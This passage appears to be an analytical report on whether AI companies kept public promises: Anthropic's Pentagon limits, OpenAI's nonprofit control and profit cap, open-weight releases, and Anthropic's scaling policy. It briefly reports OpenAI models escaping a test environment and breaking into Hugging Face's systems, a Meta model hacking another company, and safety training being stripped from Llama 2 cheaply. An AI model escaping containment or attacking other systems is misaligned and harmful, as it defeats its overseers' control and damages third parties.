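The outcome for both limits is "kept". A customer demanded that Anthropic drop them, set a deadline and specified the punishment for refusing. Anthropic refused two days later, knowing about the threatened designation, so it accepted a serious risk even if the eventual loss turns out to be modest. None of the earlier cases, including Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon cloud contest in 2018, involved a comparable threat.

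The case is less clear because the limits were mostly contract terms until early 2026. Amodei called for "bright red lines" on these subjects in a January essay, but Anthropic made its most explicit public promise under pressure, on the day it refused, and had had little time to abandon it. In the same month as the refusal, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, so its firmness here is weak evidence of how it treats its other commitments.

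It is also unclear how far Anthropic would have compromised. It kept negotiating after the designation, and Michael thought a deal was near. He may have been too hopeful, or the new draft may have softened the limits in ways Anthropic could accept. Other parts of the government have kept working with the company. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun using Mythos. The order does not give the terms, so it does not show whether the surveillance limit applied.

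Anthropic's refusal to change its contract is also not evidence that the Pentagon obeyed it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and relied on the Pentagon to respect both limits. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon crossed either one.

If Claude becomes reliable enough, Anthropic could later supply it for fully autonomous weapons without breaking its stated limit. Without a published standard for reliability, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had given in to pressure.

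## OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control and capped profits

OpenAI's earliest promises were about its own structure. Between 2015 and 2019, it publicly promised to put humanity ahead of investors, give a nonprofit board control of the business, and cap investors' returns. In October 2025, it narrowed the board's control and removed the cap.

### The promises of 2015, 2018 and 2019

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It also encouraged its researchers to publish their work. The statement describes OpenAI and its aims but doesn't rule out a for-profit business later, so it contains no red line, although a donor could easily have read one into it.

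The wording of the statement on OpenAI's website has changed slightly from the original. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted the same day, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". The company later cut "safely" from its mission statement too, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

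OpenAI made firmer commitments in its 2018 Charter. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

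This clause is a red line because it specifies what OpenAI will do and what would trigger it. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need around $10 billion to build AGI. It had raised about $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024). It therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that could take money from investors but would limit their returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that any returns above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. It expected to negotiate lower limits with later investors.

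OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but it was less firm about the structure, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Four years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it still presented the structure as a safeguard. It said the profit cap removed the incentive to capture value without limit and to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It listed the Charter's clause on assisting other projects as another safeguard.

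### What a hundredfold cap allowed

TechCrunch illustrated the cap at the time with a $10 million investment, which would reach the limit only after returning $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive money from the cap only if returns exceeded that limit.

| What a $10 million stake would earn without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
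| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Even successful start-ups rarely return a hundred times what investors put in, so the cap did little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition. It was meant for a case where AGI made its owners far richer than any earlier technology had. Most of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

Later investors accepted lower caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment would have stopped earning at $90 million. The Fletcher School at Tufts University reports that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment. That may be a mistake, because OpenAI had set that cap only for its first round of investors, and OpenAI says Microsoft's $1 billion came after that round.

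### How the nonprofit's control worked, and November 2023

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, investors could not elect or replace the directors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

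The company had a contractual duty to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and safety advocates against the later restructuring, traced this duty to the company's operating agreement. The nonprofit's directors also had duties under charity law. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, could enforce those duties.

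On 17 November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the board to do its job. The board gave no examples and did not mention a dispute about safety. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who came from outside the company and held no equity in it.

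The dismissal lasted five days. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman came back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

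Nobody had legally overruled the board, and Microsoft had no seat or vote on it. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and both could go elsewhere. The board had little choice but to give way, because it could have ended up governing an almost empty company.

OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control was legally kept in November 2023, since the board was free to dismiss the chief executive and did so. But the promise had never covered what would happen if the staff sided with him. The episode leaves open whether a nonprofit board could stop OpenAI's management in other circumstances. These directors asked employees to accept a drastic decision without explaining it, and a board with evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more support.

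### The plan to separate, and the retreat

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024. The Fletcher School reports that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business without limits on profit. OpenAI agreed to these terms before it published a plan to drop the profit cap it had publicly promised.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it again needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. It did need the capital, but that does not explain why the nonprofit also had to give up control, since investors had supplied billions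 of dollars under the old arrangement.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024.

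OpenAI did not reverse its plan to remove the profit cap. Altman wrote that a capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Competition makes it less likely that any one company will earn hundreds of times what its investors put in, so investors would rarely have reached the cap, and keeping it would have cost them little. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable anyway, which is the case OpenAI created it for. Altman's better practical argument was that the structure was complicated. Investors may avoid a company whose terms they struggle to value, even if they never expect a particular term to apply.

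### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the Group, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

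The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that appear in Delaware's announcement and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
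- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the Group's board but not sit on it. Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off the Group's board.
- The Group must publish the Charter, and must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

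The safety rule is stricter than the balancing of interests the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. It also has legal force, unlike most of the promises in the earlier cases. The California memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco.

The Foundation's general control is weaker than it looks. In October 2025, seven of its eight directors also sat on the Group's board. To dismiss the Group's directors for taking too many risks, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the Group's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

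The Foundation can also give its control away. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, "Class N", and the California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The board must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

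### Which promises survived

| Promise | What remains of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit board controls the business | Power to appoint and remove directors, and authority over safety | Revised |
| The mission comes before investors' returns | A binding rule for safety and security decisions only | Revised |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once OpenAI builds it | No special right | Dropped |
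| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assists it | The text of the Charter | Untested |
| Returns above a cap go to the nonprofit | Nothing | Dropped |

OpenAI dropped the profit cap and kept nonprofit control mostly in form. The Foundation can formally choose the Group's directors, but it no longer manages the business, and almost the same people sit on both boards. On safety, the Foundation keeps substantive control, at least on paper, because the safety committee can stop a release and the Group's directors may not weigh profits against safety.

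Whether the nonprofit lost money when OpenAI abolished the cap depends on how successful the company becomes. Before the change, the nonprofit's equity stake was reportedly about 2 per cent, and nearly all of its potential wealth lay in profits above investors' caps. If the caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, and OpenAI eventually distributed $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $200 billion under the old rules, compared with $312 billion from its new 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI distributed $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $2 trillion under the old rules, but only $780 billion under the new ones. It would receive the same amount under either set of rules if OpenAI distributed about $1.35 trillion.

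OpenAI has not published the investors' actual caps, and the example leaves out the warrant, the 2 per cent stake and any later dilution of the Foundation's shares. It still shows that the change generally gave the nonprofit more money if OpenAI is moderately successful and less if it is extremely successful. The Foundation can also sell shares and spend the money now, whereas profits above the caps might never have arrived. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages haste, since the Foundation earns more if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline and also houses the committee that decides whether to delay a model.

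The Charter's clause on assisting a rival is harder to classify. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without it, but the Charter was still on the company's website in September with the clause intact, and the California memorandum requires the Group to publish it. Euronews (2026) therefore overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Still, Not For Private Gain doubts that the clause legally binds the company, because the Group's certificate of incorporation does not include it.

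The Charter's clause may soon be triggered. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, any laboratory close behind OpenAI probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which is the Charter's example of a trigger. However, the clause applies only if the other project comes close "before we do". OpenAI can avoid it as long as it believes that it is ahead or that the rival is not careful enough, and it has not explained how it would decide either question.

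### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Altman when it began, left its board in 2018, and sued in federal court in 2024. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, arguing that money given for a charitable purpose must continue to serve it, and he sought $150 billion. By OpenAI's figures, he had given under $46 million, less than a third of the $137 million in cash donations. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

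The verdict settled Musk's claims but did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its word to the public. A donor has to prove that the defendants wronged him in a way the law recognises. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Attorney General Jennings had already accepted the restructuring.

The trial did produce the best evidence so far on whether the Safety and Security Committee has any effect. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia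 Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony counts against that view, as does the attempt to dismiss Altman. But Kolter did not say how long the two delays lasted or why the committee requested them, so they may have been minor.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight role. Even so, the description is odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt any release.

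### The first year under the new rules

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company. Containing its models is a safety and security issue, and OpenAI had agreed to consider only its mission on such issues. Two months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that condition. According to the review, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it.

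This is weaker evidence of a breach than it may seem, because employees can misjudge a danger without putting profit first, and the condition concerns what directors consider, not whether they reach the right answer. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not said what the committee knew before the break-in.

The review's more general complaint was that the Foundation had too few resources for oversight. Ten months after the restructuring, it had no chief executive, and there was no public sign that it employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the Group. A committee without staff depends on the company for most of its information. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of its stake, which had risen to nearly $200 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) had announced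 a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks, but gave no date for spending it.

The Foundation has since strengthened its board by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. The Foundation says he is joining the safety committee and will attend the Group's board only as an observer. His appointment gives the Foundation the second separate director that Delaware required. California's memorandum called for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which on a strict reading meant someone already on it in October 2025. A new director with Christiano's experience serves the condition's purpose at least as well.

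### Plans to list shares

OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027. In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September.

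A listing would not necessarily end the Foundation's control, because Class N shares can exist alongside publicly traded ones, but it could weaken the Foundation's protection against other shareholders. If removing a director takes two thirds of all shares and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must vote in favour. If new share sales diluted the Foundation to 15 per cent, that figure would fall to about 78 per cent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

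### Anthropic's trust and xAI's change of status

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem without a controlling nonprofit. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold special "Class T" shares that let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they elect was to grow in stages, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees do not run the company themselves, and the original design gave them no committee with the power to halt a model.

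The trust also had a weakness that OpenAI's old structure lacked, a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended the arrangement as an experiment that might need correcting, but shareholders are most likely to want to correct it when the trustees have cost them money. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its shareholders were employees and private investors, many of whom had backed the company knowing about the trust. Public investors have made no such choice, so if the failsafe carried over into the listed company, it would be easier to use against the trustees.

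Nobody outside xAI had a comparable say in the company. Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that it had given up that status by May 2024. The change drew so little attention that Altman's letter of May 2025 still named xAI as an AI lab with this structure. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI's change was not a breach, because choosing a legal form is not a promise to keep it, and xAI had raised its money from investors, not donors. OpenAI Group could not change its mission as quietly, because it would need written approval from the Foundation, which would first have to notify California's attorney general.

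## Promises to publish model weights

Most red lines commit a company to refrain from something, but a promise to publish a model's weights requires it to act, so the company breaks the promise by doing nothing. A model has open weights when anyone may download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. Companies often call such models "open source", although strictly an open-source model must also have a licence without major restrictions and come with enough information about its training for others to study it.

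Meta argued for open weights more forcefully than any other large American developer, but in April 2026 it released a new flagship model without publishing its weights.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for publishing model weights in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 the same day, including its largest version, with 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals on most of the world's servers. He told developers that they could train an open model further on their own data, keep that data private, and stop depending on a supplier that might change its terms. He also said that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

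Zuckerberg argued that wide access improves safety because it lets large, well-resourced institutions check the power of small malicious groups. He thought that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. He also wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", because Meta did not depend on selling access to its models (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose'*).

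The letter argues for publishing but does not commit Meta to publishing any future model. Zuckerberg had come closer to a commitment in January 2024, when he said Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly". But this was a goal rather than a promise, and "responsibly" leaves Meta free to withhold a model it considers too dangerous. In the Llama 3.1 announcement, Meta said it was "committed to openly accessible AI", but it could meet that commitment by publishing any reasonably good model.

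Zuckerberg had also stated an exception before he wrote the letter, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. He repeated the point in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, writing that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call that day, he denied that his thinking had changed much and said Meta had never published everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He added that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors.

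The July letter changed the emphasis, but the exception was already more than a year old. The technology writer M.G. Siegler responded to the letter with "Bye bye open source" and called it a huge shift in mentality.

### What Meta published and what it kept

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a model, codenamed Avocado, that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said Meta might launch it as a closed model. The plan undercut the argument in the 2024 letter, since a company that sells access to its best model does lose revenue when it gives the weights away.

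| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Withheld |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters | Published, with some limits on commercial use |

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) noted that it was at first more closed than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gave no reason for withholding the weights. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public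 model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta did not give safety as its reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights, so calling the decision a precaution would be guessing at its motive. It could have made a safety argument, however. Meta reported that the model was within safe margins on the catastrophic risks it had measured "given its deployment context". Part of the protection came from guardrails that Meta ran around the model, and anyone who downloaded the weights could run them without those guardrails. The test results therefore did not show that publishing the weights would have been safe.

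Meta partly returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small model made by distillation, which means it was trained to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". People could download and modify the model, but Meta did not release everything that went into making it (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

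On the same day, Meta said it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 was then the most advanced model Meta had on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Meta published the open version as Muse Spark Open 66 days later. It was no longer Meta's best model by then, because the company had released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days before the open release, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called "our most capable models". Customers could use those models only through Meta's own services.

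When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, soon said that for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

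### Whether Meta broke a promise

Meta never promised to publish its best model. It argued for publishing, did so for several years, and stated an exception early on. Publishing its best model was a practice, like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, so Meta could end it without breaking a promise, and none of the five outcomes applies.

Meta's August 2026 statement counts as a promise because it named a model and gave a rough date. Its outcome is "kept", since PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the version Meta had named, and nine weeks is a fair reading of "coming weeks". Meta gave up less by keeping the promise than it had seemed to in August, because it had something better to sell by the time it released the weights.

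Developers still have a legitimate complaint, because Zuckerberg had recommended Llama as a way to avoid depending on a company that could change its terms. Those who took his advice still have the Llama weights but have no claim to its successors, so they did depend on Meta for newer models. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with him that AI should be spread widely but calls him the last person to trust to do it.

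### Musk's dates for Grok

Elon Musk's promises about xAI's Grok models are easier to judge than Meta's statements, because he usually attached a date.

| When Musk said it | What he promised | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | To open-source Grok "this week" | xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March | Kept |
| February 2025 | To publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months | xAI published a version, Grok 2.5, on 23 August 2025 | Kept, after six months |
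| Early August 2025 | To publish Grok 2 the next week | The same release, about a week late | Kept late |
| 23 August 2025 | To make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months" | Apparently still unpublished in August 2026 | Apparently breached |

In February 2025 Musk also said that xAI would publish the weights of each Grok version once the next was fully out. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so Grok 3's weights were due soon afterwards. Musk later moved the date to about February 2026.

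The evidence that xAI missed that date is indirect. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 had about 3 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Muse Spark Open. In August 2026, Axios described Meta's models as the largest American open ones, which would have been wrong if xAI had already published Grok 3. This passing remark is not proof, but a release of that size would have been hard to overlook. If xAI was six months late, the word "about" in the promise does not excuse the delay.

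Musk's promises also show that a company can release a model openly without giving up much. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before, it was already selling two newer generations. The licence also protected xAI from competitors by barring people from using the model to train other large models.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI's founding statement encouraged researchers to publish but did not promise to release model weights. Its founders also privately held a narrower idea of openness than many outsiders took from the name. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk,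 then co-chair, replied "Yup".

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but withheld those of its main language models from GPT-3 onwards. In 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025, a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open-weight reasoning model, Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing.

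On 31 March 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". OpenAI postponed the release twice. The second time, in July, Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI kept the promise on 5 August 2025, when it published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights.

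The delay led to a test in which OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that somebody would try this after the release. OpenAI found that even this version did not reach the "high" level of risk in its own safety framework. The test was useful because it measured what a malicious user could turn the model into, whereas testing whether the published version refuses dangerous requests measures only how it behaves before anyone alters it.

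### Moonshot and Alibaba

By 2026 Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI. Two American open models came out that October, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam. Without them, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, more than 20 Chinese open models would have beaten the best Western one. He estimated that the two releases had roughly halved the gap.

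Chinese developers differ in how much they publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Lambert names it among the Chinese models that the new American ones had to compete with. Alibaba has published many smaller Qwen models but has kept models in its Max line, such as Qwen2.5-Max, closed. Like Meta in October, it lets anyone download strong models and keeps a better one for paying customers.

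### A release that cannot be undone

Suppose a company discovers, a month after launch, that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can add a filter that day, search its records for people who asked for that help, and close their accounts. It can also switch the model off, as happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after a jailbreak. If the company has published the weights, it can do none of this, because copies are already on computers it cannot access. A public warning would also tell malicious users what the model can do.

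Users can also remove the safeguards built into an open model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while leaving its general abilities largely intact. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be open. Meta also invites developers to train the model further and points them to software for doing so. Most will have harmless purposes, but nothing restricts the software to those purposes. Meta says the model runs on two desktop computers, so its size does not keep it out of reach.

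A company cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, but if it wrongly withholds them, it can publish them later. This makes a promise to publish different from a promise to refuse weapons work or to cap investors' profits. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse may therefore want a company to break its promise to publish if late tests reveal a danger. Breaking it would still damage the company's credibility, but that may be the smaller harm.

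One argument for holding companies to such promises is that they have reason to overstate the danger of releasing weights, because a closed model earns more money and gives its owner more control over customers. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with Glimmer, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warned against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. Outside researchers also cannot examine a closed model's weights. And withholding weights does little to prevent misuse when equally capable models are already available. Muse Spark Open trailed the best Chinese open models, so it probably gave malicious users few abilities they could not already get.

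That last argument weakens as a model approaches the frontier. Meta presented Muse Wonder as a frontier model, so publishing it could have given everyone abilities that no open model yet offered. Zuckerberg's essay had appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to the headline of Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Publishing older or weaker models while holding back the best is therefore a defensible safety policy. A company that cared only about sales would do the same, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether the motive is safety.

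A better guide is whether the company named a danger, tested for it and acted on the result. In 2025, OpenAI gave a safety reason for its delay, tested what a malicious user could turn the model into, and published the weights when the result was reassuring. Meta gave no reason in April 2026. In October, Wang cited security and performance but did not name a test that Muse Wonder had failed.

A company could reduce the conflict by promising to publish unless a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Meta has moved some way towards this. In August, Zuckerberg said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them. Meta's October announcement says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in Meta's framework, but does not mention the board. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says that a full evaluation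 report will follow "soon", so readers will only be able to check that report for serious flaws after the weights are out.

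## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's central promise was that Anthropic would stop training and releasing stronger models if it could not make them safe enough in time. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In November it announced that it had reached a threshold much like one at which the promise would have applied.

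### How the policy worked

The policy grouped precautions into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). ASL-2 safeguards applied to the models Anthropic had in 2023, and stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

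Moving up a level took four steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals.
2. If a model reached a capability threshold, it needed the safeguards of the next level.
3. Anthropic then had to put those safeguards in place, both against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
4. If it could not do so in time, it had to stop training or releasing the model until it could.

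Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. This implies a duty to pause, because Anthropic would have to stop training such a model if the safeguards were late.

### One threshold, from test to consequence

A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use them. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic tested its models whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold.

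Suppose Anthropic tests a model trained with 100 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, it can continue under ASL-2 only if it is confident that a model trained with 600 units would be below the threshold. It must test again by 400 units. If that test shows warning signs, Anthropic can still train up to 600 units before it risks crossing the threshold, and use that time to finish the ASL-3 safeguards. It must stop training at 600 units if the safeguards are not ready.

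In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests and the buffer with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt became a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards under this rule in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, though it had no proof that the risk was high.

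Anthropic had outlined the safeguards in advance. It planned to vet customers who needed looser rules, block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers, run a slower second check on what got through, and patch new jailbreaks quickly. To protect its model weights, it planned to require several people to approve access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

The safeguards were ready when Anthropic needed them, so it kept its promise to adopt ASL-3, and its promise to pause remained untested. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, gives an inside account of the effort in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. The classifiers also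 annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. He is less sure that this was the best use of the effort.

### Minor breaches and looser rules

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the policy in its first year:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had changed its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
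- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

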